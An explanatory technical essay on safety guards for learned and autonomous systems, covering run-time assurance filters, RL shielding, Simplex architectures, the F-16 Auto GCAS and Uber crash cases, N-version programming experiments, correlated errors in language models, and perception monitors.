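*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter tested on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, and estimates how close the aircraft is to a state from which the manoeuvre would no longer work. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's. The backup's share rises from zero well inside the safe region to one at the edge, which avoids both an abrupt switch and a computationally heavy optimisation.

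In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its altitude, acceleration and airspace limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Such attempts are a good test of a guard that makes no assumptions about the main controller. But the main controller was a human, and 14 scenarios are too few to learn much about rare failures.

A filter protects only against the failures its constraints describe. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that run-time filters for vehicles mostly test for collisions and road boundaries, and may accept a command that leaves the vehicle without enough resources to complete its journey. A filter, like a safety bag, can also fail together with the planner if both rely on the same corrupted camera images or map, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns.

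### Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by rewards. Mistakes that are harmless in a simulator can break a real robot or hurt someone, so engineers may add a shield, which removes unsafe actions before the program can take them. Hobbs and colleagues treat shielding as run-time assurance applied during training.

Suppose the factory robot from the earlier example is moving at 8 metres per second, 7.5 metres from the wall, and its learning program can accelerate, hold the speed or brake. Accelerating would leave the robot unable to stop in time, so the shield removes that action. Holding the speed for 0.1 seconds would leave 6.7 metres, and the robot needs 6.4 to stop, so the shield lets the program choose between holding and braking. If the program holds the speed, doing so for another 0.1 seconds would leave only 5.9 metres,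 so the shield removes that action too and the program can only brake.

Listing every safe action is practical when there are few of them. When steering and speed commands are continuous, a predictive shield tests only the action the program proposes. It simulates that action followed by the backup manoeuvre, and substitutes the backup if the result is unsafe.

Shielding affects what the program learns. Suppose the program chooses to accelerate towards a wall, the shield makes the robot brake, and the training software records the result under "accelerate". The program will then learn that accelerating towards a wall is harmless. The software should record the action the robot actually took, and may also deduct reward each time the shield intervenes. Even so, a program that was never trained on the consequences of a bad action may keep proposing it, so removing the shield after training is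 risky. The shield also needs a model of the robot before training begins, which is hard to provide for poorly understood tasks, where trial and error is most attractive.

### Simplex around neural networks

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built Simplex systems around two neural controllers and tested them on real machines. They ran the neural network and the safety software on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. The network's side ran ordinary Linux, while the other side ran the safety monitor and the fallback and controlled the motors, so a crash or cyberattack on the Linux side could not directly reach any of these.

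The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that has to balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. A neural network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, balanced the rod, and the fallback was a standard linear controller. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor combined the angles and angular speeds of the arm and rod into an instability index. The index was 0 when the rod was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover. The monitor switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. It also checked that the network's commands arrived on time.

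When someone pushed the rod hard, the network began to lose control of it. The fallback took over, steadied the rod and returned control to the network. Over 10,000 samples, the round trip from the safety side to the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, and the control cycle was 4 milliseconds long. The slowest trip therefore took almost the whole cycle, which an average would not have shown.

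The pendulum's monitor also omitted part of the Simplex rule, because it tested only the current state and didn't predict the state that the network's next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues accept that a guarantee needs this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and the omission caused no problems in their experiments. They also simulated the fallback from points on the edge of the set, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and it never failed. These are reasonable grounds for a laboratory pendulum, but a car or an aircraft would need the prediction.

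The second machine was a small rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through office corridors. Its fallback used only laser distances and had three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one, and in the innermost it stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. The rover stopped in time when the team sent it straight at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor ordered a stop within 0.1 seconds. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the rover swerved more than usual, but the limits kept its speed down and it finished the course.

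The side zones gave less protection than the front one. The team kept them small partly because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the corridor, which was only 2 metres wide, and partly because the network could not command more than 1 metre per second. The simulated attack removed that speed limit. The rover didn't hit anything, but its safety at the sides depended on the component that the design treats as untrustworthy.

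The experiments show that the architecture can work with real neural controllers on modest hardware, but they are mostly individual demonstrations, so they give no failure rate. Research on larger models is at an earlier stage. As part of a research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer with a verified controller for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

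### The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him about his altitude and then told him to pull up. His instructor, flying nearby, shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

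An alert alone would not have saved the pilot, because he could not hear it. Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain below and flies the recovery itself. It resembles a Simplex system in which the pilot is the unverified main controller.

Fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose, so a collision-avoidance system that kept pulling them up would disrupt their missions, and they might switch it off. The designers therefore required the system first to do no harm, then not to impede the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited it with saving roughly ten pilots.

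This is unusually strong evidence for a guard with full authority, because each save was a real aircraft about to hit the ground. It has limits as evidence for autonomous systems generally. The count of saves doesn't show how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to act. The system also has two advantages that a car lacks, since the ground stays where the map shows it and one manoeuvre is nearly always the right response.

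### The Uber crash

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 also had a rule against needless intervention, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described in its 2019 report. Uber's software sometimes detected emergencies that did not exist, and braking hard for a false alarm is dangerous in traffic. The developers therefore programmed the car to hold back its planned braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over.

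Because the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. After the one-second wait, 0.2 seconds were left. The software was allowed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer do that, so the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the steering wheel just before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

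The car was travelling at about 19 metres per second and was 23 metres from the pedestrian when the software detected the emergency. Slowing by 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 26 metres to stop. By this rough calculation, which ignores the time the brakes take to build up force, braking at once instead of waiting would not quite have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the impact speed to about 6.5 metres per second (15 miles an hour). The pedestrian might also have had time to step clear.

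The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control, partly because the radars of the two systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Although the manufacturer ran these simulations itself, they suggest that the car already had an independent safety system that might well have saved her.

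Auto GCAS also delays its intervention to avoid false alarms, but it waits only while the recovery manoeuvre can still succeed. Uber's timer ran for a full second regardless of how much time was left, and the system's fallback was a person who got a fifth of a second's warning. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed the software to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

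## Building diverse versions and testing whether they fail together

When Volvo's emergency braking was left on, Uber's test cars had two separately designed systems that could stop for a pedestrian. The second system helps only if it works when the first one fails.

Design diversity is meant to make redundant versions of a system less likely to fail together. Its best-known form in software is N-version programming, in which the system compares the outputs of separately written programs.

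### Stopping on disagreement, or voting

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two early uses of multi-version programming. On the Airbus A310, two versions of a program, running on different microprocessors, controlled the slats and flaps, the surfaces that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. The system compared their outputs continuously and, if they differed by more than a threshold, disconnected itself after a set delay. The crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without it. Swedish State Railways used two versions of a program to control points and signals around Gothenburg. If the versions disagreed, the signals turned red.

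Two versions are enough in both cases, as two sensors are for MCAS, because the system can stop when they disagree. Voting among three versions keeps a system running but is less safe, because a pair is dangerous only if both versions are wrong, while a triple gives a wrong answer if any two are. Bishop (1995) compares the two arrangements in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. If each version has a 90% chance of containing no faults, both versions in a pair will be faulty 1% of the time, and at least two in a triple will be faulty 2.8% of the time.

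Correct versions can also disagree. In Bishop's example, two trains need the same stretch of track and either could safely go first, so one version might stop one train while another version stops the other. Designers can prevent this by making the versions vote on intermediate decisions too, but all the teams must then organise their programs around the same decisions, which leaves less room for diversity. Some nuclear plants avoid the problem by not voting between the versions. In CANDU reactors, two different computer systems each trigger their own shutdown mechanism. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, describe a similar arrangement as common in nuclear protection, with each channel reading its own plant data.

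### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Early calculations of the benefit of N-version programming assumed that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this by having nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program used up to 100 radar points to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results into a decision. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results.

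Knight and Leveson took the specification from an earlier experiment and rewrote it to remove the ambiguities that experiment had exposed. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the acceptance test wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

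Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the programs on a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of the 241 results differed or the program crashed. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If one such event occurs every ten minutes, a million equal about twenty years of use.

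The programs were very reliable individually. Of the 27, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these inputs.

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
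| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincidences would occur even if the failures were independent. To find out how many, Knight and Leveson estimated each version's failure probability, p₁ to p₂₇, from its own results. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

A similar sum gives P₁, the probability that exactly one version fails, so the probability of two or more failures is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. In n tests, the expected number of coincidences is nP, with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)). Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*, a blog post, puts the expected number at about 127, which makes the standard deviation about 11. Knight and Leveson found that the actual number was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected number. Anything above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence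 level.

They located 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of these programs. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Another shared mistake was to test whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees but not 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

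Programs could also fail together because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that some apparently unrelated errors caused correlated failures because certain special cases in the input are difficult for several parts of the solution. Separating the teams more strictly would not remove this cause. The students were already on opposite sides of the United States, and the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

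### Objections and later experiments

The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes and answers their objections. The critics argued that work by students without a prescribed method does not represent proper N-version programming, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a problem with a six-page specification was too small to allow much diversity. An experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which used stricter procedures and a 64-page specification, had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

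Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, not coincident failures, and had never tested for independence. Their own programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. They thought the longer UCLA specification allowed less diversity than their own because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results.

Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures. If two of three versions are wrong in different ways, the voter can detect the disagreement, but they counted this as a failure of the whole system. They answered that a system that produces no output when it should has also failed. This is right for an aircraft that needs a command at every moment, but a detected disagreement is much less serious than a wrong command for a railway that can turn its signals red.

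The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a later NASA experiment, in which programmers from four universities wrote 20 versions of a program for an aircraft's navigation sensors. Its results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently, and Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it. But published estimates of how much voting helped vary widely. Bishop reports that the average triple failed only four times less often than a single version. The average failure rates that Knight and Leveson list in their reply, 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, imply a factor of 30. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, gives a factor of 80 to 330, based on a model that sets upper and lower bounds on the failure rate.

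Cai and colleagues also ran their own experiment on the same problem, with a corrected specification. 34 teams of four students in Hong Kong each wrote a version in 2002. Thirty of the versions passed all 100,000 of the final tests. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, but there were only 57 inputs on which two of them failed together. If the versions failed independently, multiplying their failure rates gives about 63 expected coincidences, which is close to the observed total. Individual pairs were further from the prediction. One pair failed together 25 times when about 8 would be expected, and another pair never did when about 17 would be expected.

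From these results, Cai and colleagues calculated that the average triple was about 15,000 times as reliable as a single version. This figure is too high, because they counted each coincident failure in only one triple. Any two of the 34 versions belong to 32 of the 5,984 possible triples, and when both are wrong, the vote fails in all 32. Correcting this error reduces the gain to about 460 times. The gain is still large mainly because many versions had no detected faults, and a triple with two such versions always gives the right answer in these tests.

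In their 2001 research review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini judged that diversity clearly improves reliability but that there was no agreement on how much. The experimental results support both judgements.

### Why separate teams fail together

The theory explains why keeping the teams apart is not enough. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. The difficulty θ(x) of an input x is the fraction of their programs that would fail on it. If someone picks two of these programs at random, and the programmers did not communicate, each program fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².

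The system then meets inputs at random. The average probability that one program fails is the mean of θ, written E[θ]. The probability that both fail is the mean of θ², and by the definition of variance

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so on average separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

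Suppose the difficulty is 0.0001 on 99% of inputs and 0.1 on the other 1%. The mean difficulty is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.0011. If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of this mean, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability is 0.99 × 0.0001² + 0.01 × 0.1², or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is 83 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the difficult 1%. If one program fails, the input is probably a difficult one, and the other program has a 9% chance of failing too.

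A vote among three such programs fails with a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of which comes from 0.01 × (3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³). The vote is therefore about four times as reliable as a single program, whereas it would be 300 times as reliable if the programs failed independently.

Adding versions improves reliability, but slowly. In an example that Eckhardt and Lee constructed, the average program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs and the target is one failure in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough. Eckhardt and Lee assume that some inputs are harder than others, and with the spread of difficulty they chose, the system needs 17. On any input where more than half of the programs would fail, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong. If 60% would fail, for example, a vote among three is wrong 65% of the time.

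Difficulty can vary even when no programmer finds any part of the problem hard. Bishop describes an effect called error masking. Suppose a program outputs true if any of several conditions is true, and each of two versions gets a different condition wrong on a fraction e of inputs, independently of the other. The errors are visible only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on a fraction P₀ of inputs. Each version therefore fails with a probability of about eP₀, and both fail together with a probability of about e²P₀. If their failures were independent, the joint probability would be about e²P₀², so joint failures are 1/P₀ times as common as they would be under independence, or 50 times as common if P₀ is 0.02.

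Knight and Leveson's missile program contains many steps that can mask errors, and Bishop suggests it may be close to a worst case. That is a good reason not to apply their factor of ten to other programs. But it doesn't justify assuming that versions fail independently, because the versions written for the NASA problem failed together even though that problem had little scope for masking.

### Using methods with different weaknesses

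Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to two development methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every input. The probability of joint failure becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

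In the earlier example, suppose that method B also has a difficulty of 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest, but that none of its difficult inputs are difficult for method A. The probability of joint failure falls to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, nearly six times lower than under independence. But if just a tenth of method A's difficult inputs are also difficult for method B, the probability rises to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, about eight times higher than under independence.

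Bishop gives a real example of negative correlation from the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote protection programs for a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up study, researchers switched individual faults on and off in early versions of the programs. Some faults in one program produced only wrong 1s, and the matching faults in another produced only wrong 0s. These faults could not make both programs wrong at once, because the correct value can't be both 0 and 1. The teams did not plan this, and other pairs of faults in the same programs had strong positive correlations. Engineers can use the model to decide what to look for, but they still have to find methods with different weaknesses and measure the result.

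Many of the positive correlations came from the specification, which all the teams shared. In an experiment on a German reactor program, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. Voting between versions can't catch a specification mistake that all of them repeat. Bishop therefore suggests using diversity at a higher level where possible, for example with two protection systems that detect the same danger in different ways.

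### Diversity between learned components

Developers can diversify learned components by varying the training data, architecture, sensors or task. Changing only the architecture (the network's internal structure) is easy, but both versions still learn from the same examples. If the dataset contains few people in wheelchairs, both may miss them. Collecting separate data for each version helps, unless the labelers of both datasets follow the same instructions. An error in those instructions can then affect both versions, as an error in a shared specification would.

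Using different sensors can change which situations are difficult. Suppose a robot works at night 10% of the time, and its camera network misses 5% of people at night and 0.1% by day, for an overall miss rate of 0.59%. If a second camera network with the same difficulties were added, both would miss about 25 people in 100,000. A laser-based detector that misses 0.5% of people, day and night, is by itself hardly better than the second camera network. But pairing it with the first camera network would reduce the joint misses to about 3 in 100,000, because darkness doesn't affect the laser. Heavy fog can affect both cameras and lasers, so this calculation would be too optimistic in places where fog is common.

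Giving networks different tasks can also make them less likely to fail together. One network might label each object while another only estimates which parts of the floor are free. A person in an unusual costume may be hard to label but still clearly occupies part of the floor. Other problems, such as a dirty lens, can still affect both networks.

Researchers can measure shared errors on a large scale in language models, because many companies have built them and they can all answer the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

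When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. The same was true of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. A designer who chooses the two best models available may therefore get less diversity than with two weaker ones. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade other models overrates weaker ones, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

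These percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, which also affects a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) covers both in a test of 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. On questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. If the 15 models had failed independently and each had been right 80% of the time, the vote would have been right on more than 99% of the questions.

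Averaging numerical answers has the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models, including the now outdated GPT-4o, on 568 forecasting questions. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors and this correlation reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, since a surprising event can make every sensible forecaster wrong at once, but the study cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

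### Programs written by language models

Cost was always a practical objection to N-version programming, because three versions need three teams. Coding agents, language models that can write, run and correct programs, make extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used these agents to repeat the Knight and Leveson experiment with the original specification.

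Twenty-three models, run through five agent systems, each attempted the program in three programming languages, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. All 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Twenty-seven (56%) never failed, compared with 22% of the students' programs in 1984. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs, slightly more than the worst student program.

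The failures were again not independent. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the programming language or the agent system did not remove the problem. Of 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three, but a smaller circle can contain the points if they form a long, thin triangle.

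Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible triples of programs. The average triple failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for the average single program. No triple failed on more than 419 inputs, and 68% never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages overstate the gain for a typical program, because a single program accounts for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average program would have failed on about 173 inputs, not far above the 131 for triples. The published figures also imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A random triple contains at least two of those 18 programs about 31% of the time, so these shared failures alone produce the average of 131 failures per triple. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, a small set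 of difficult inputs accounts for nearly all the failures that remain after voting.

Voting among easily generated versions therefore protects well against one unusually bad program, but much less well against a mistake that many models make. The experiment covers only one problem, whose specification is decades old and well known to researchers. The models' training data may include discussions of it, which could make their programs better, more alike, or both.

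### Choosing and measuring diversity

An engineer considering a second version should first ask what will happen when the versions disagree. The answer determines whether two versions are enough or the system also needs a third version or a fallback.

The engineer should next list what the versions would share, including the specification, training data, labelling instructions, sensors, base model and staff, and then vary whatever is most likely to cause a dangerous failure. If the main worry is that a camera network will miss people in the dark, a laser is a better choice than a second network that uses the same camera. If the main worry is a mistake in the specification, the second version should detect the danger in a different way, since having another team work from the same document won't help.

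Both versions then have to run on the same test cases, with the correct answers known. Comparing the versions only with each other takes little effort, and it found 31 of 33 faults in a repeat of the reactor project that Bishop describes. But it can't find a mistake that produces the same wrong output in every version. The engineer should record which versions fail on each case, because a total for each version doesn't show whether they failed on the same cases.

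Suppose a camera network and a laser-based detector run on 100,000 separate scenes, each with a person in it. The camera network misses 500 people and the laser detector misses 400. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to miss the same 2 people, but in the test both miss the same 50. The safety case should use the measured figure of 50. The laser detector is still worth having, because it finds 90% of the people that the camera network misses.

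The engineer should then sort the 50 joint misses by conditions. If 40 of them come from 3,000 scenes with heavy rain, the joint miss rate is 1.3% in rain and about 0.01% in the other scenes. A third detector with the same weakness would do little to lower the rate in rain. Adding a radar or keeping the robot indoors when it rains would help more. The test set also needs enough difficult scenes, because with only 30 rainy scenes the test would probably have found no joint misses in rain. The engineer must then weight the results for each condition by how often the robot meets that condition in use.

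*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. If engineers retrain both detectors on the same 50 missed scenes, they can no longer use those scenes to measure how the detectors fail together, so they need new scenes for the final measurement.

The engineer should also ask what the same money would achieve on a single version. Knight and Leveson complained that almost none of the experiments had made this comparison. Bishop's calculations suggest that diversity works best when the versions are already good. If each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, a triple is no more likely to have a fault-free majority than a single version is to be fault-free. At 90%, the triple's risk of lacking that majority is about a third of the single version's risk of having a fault, and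 at 99% it is about a thirtieth. These figures assume that the chances are independent and that faulty versions always fail together.

The measurement needs repeating whenever a supplier updates a model, because two products may be more closely related than they appear. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related.

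## Monitoring learned perception

The rule "brake before reaching a pedestrian" has no effect if the network that finds pedestrians misses one. Besides adding a second detector, engineers can use a perception monitor, which runs alongside the network and raises an alert when the network's output is probably wrong.

### Four threats

Ferreira and colleagues describe four kinds of input that lead to wrong answers. The simplest is familiar data that the network gets wrong. At the time of their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, got about 9% of the test photographs wrong, even though they resembled the ones it had learned from.

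Objects from new classes can also cause errors, as with the dog for which a street-scene network had no label. Errors can also occur when fog, darkness or damaged pixels degrade the image, or when a familiar object looks unfamiliar, like an overturned truck or, for a network trained in summer, a pedestrian in winter clothes. An attacker can alter an input so that the network fails with high confidence, for example by painting a road with black lines that the network mistakes for a lane.

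The right response to an alert depends on the threat. Software can remove haze from a foggy image, and a backup camera can replace a damaged one. Neither helps with the overturned truck, because its image is already clear. No reprocessing can produce the right label for the dog, so the car can only act cautiously. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using the broader label "vehicle" when the network can't distinguish between "car" and "truck".

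### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read the network's input, its internal activations, its output, or an estimate of its uncertainty.

Many input monitors use an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from the list. Engineers train it on the perception network's training images. They then test it on other familiar images, measure how much each reconstruction differs from its original, and choose a threshold higher than, say, 99% of the differences. In operation, the monitor reconstructs every new image and raises an alert if the difference is above the threshold. If all the training images show dry streets, the auto-encoder will probably reconstruct a snowstorm badly. But two networks can learn different features from the same data, so the auto-encoder may accurately reconstruct an image that the perception network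 gets wrong.

Activation monitors check the internal values of the perception network. The network consists of layers of small units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. In many networks this number is either zero or positive, so each neuron is either off or on. The monitor stores the on-off patterns that the training images produce in one layer, and raises an alert when a new image produces a pattern unlike any of them. A layer of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns. Even a million training images cover less than a millionth of them, so the monitor must accept near matches. If it allows a difference of up to two neurons, each stored pattern covers 821 patterns, including itself. Allowing a larger difference reduces false alarms but lets more errors go undetected. Engineers also have to choose which layer to monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues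 found no agreed guidance on which works best.

The simplest output monitors use the classifier's scores. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax converts these into percentages that add up to 100. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If the scores for "person", "cyclist" and "post" are 10, 6 and 5, softmax gives "person" 97.6%. If they are 4, 0 and −1, it still gives 97.6%, although the network responded much more weakly to all three classes. The energy score keeps this information. The monitor takes the exponential of each raw score, adds the results and takes the logarithm, which gives 10.02 in the first case and 4.02 in the second (the energy is minus this number). A threshold of 7 would accept the first answer and flag the second. Such checks need hardly any computing time. Ferreira and colleagues report that these checks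 have shown promise at detecting new classes, changed conditions and attacks, but seem to do worse at detecting the network's actual mistakes.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates a network's uncertainty. During training, many networks use dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Dropout normally stops after training, but this method keeps it on. The monitor runs the network, say, 20 times on the same image, each time with different neurons switched off, and raises an alert if the answers vary too much. For example, it would accept a probability of "pedestrian" that stays between 0.93 and 0.97, but flag one that ranges from 0.3 to 0.9. At 30 milliseconds a run, 20 runs one after another take 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 9 metres. Ferreira and colleagues judge that the existing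 approximations are either too slow for such systems or too unreliable, though they expect this could change soon.

### Checks across time, between sensors and against physics

The reasonableness checks described earlier also work on a network's output if the output describes objects with positions and sizes. An object detector usually draws a box around each object it finds. If a pedestrian's box is missing from only the middle frame of five, the network probably missed the pedestrian in that frame, because people don't disappear and reappear within a tenth of a second.

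A monitor can also check whether a detected object's size and speed are plausible. Suppose an object 1 metre tall appears 1,000 pixels high in a camera image at a distance of 1 metre, and its height in pixels is inversely proportional to its distance. A person 1.7 metres tall should then appear 85 pixels high at 20 metres. If the network draws a box 300 pixels high and labels it "pedestrian", but a laser measures the distance as 20 metres, the pedestrian would have to be 6 metres tall. If the distance then falls to 16 metres in a tenth of a second while the car is driving at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian would have to be running towards the car at 30 metres per second.

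The system's response to an implausible box matters as much as the check itself. Boxes that suddenly appear in front of the car are often false detections, but a child who runs out between parked cars also appears suddenly, and a system that deletes such boxes would delete the child's box too. Braking is safe in both cases but stops the car more often than necessary.

Checks across time also fail when a network misses the same person in every frame, because its output is then consistent. Only another source of information can reveal this kind of miss. One monitor in the survey compares a network's labelled image with laser measurements. If the network has labelled an area as empty road but the laser measures points half a metre above the ground there, one of them is wrong. Another monitor compares the boxes that a detector draws in images from two cameras, to find objects it missed in one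 of them. Ferreira and colleagues consider such comparisons very powerful, but mainly for geometrical tasks. For example, a laser can confirm that something is standing at the roadside, but not whether it is a sign that reads 30 or 80.

### Is unfamiliar data the right target?

Much of the research on perception monitors concerns out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs that differ from the training data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should instead judge monitors by how well they detect a network's wrong answers. The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is vague, and a network may be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one.

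Suppose a network trained only on clear images classifies 900 clear images and 100 foggy ones. It gets 45 of the clear images and 40 of the foggy ones wrong. A monitor that detects fog perfectly flags all 100 foggy images and none of the clear ones, so it misses 45 of the 85 errors and rejects 60 correct answers.

Unfamiliarity is still a useful sign of error because a monitor can measure it during operation, when the right answer isn't available. Ferreira and colleagues accept that input monitors work well if engineers have defined the operational design domain clearly and the network is reliable inside it. For classes the network wasn't trained on, detecting unfamiliar inputs is the same as detecting errors, because every label the network can give is wrong.

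Unfamiliar data also matter in testing. A monitor that finds most errors in fog may miss most errors caused by a damaged lens, so Ferreira and colleagues want the tests to cover every threat that the safety analysis identifies. Researchers can use the same test images whether the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar data or the network's errors. To test for errors, they only have to record whether the network got each image wrong instead of whether the image was foggy.

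### Measuring what a monitor gains and costs

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures. Each test case receives a safety score and a mission score based on its outcome.

- Safety Gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it.
- Residual Hazard is the average safety score with perfect perception minus the average with the real network and its monitor.
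- Availability Cost is the average mission score without the monitor minus the average with it.

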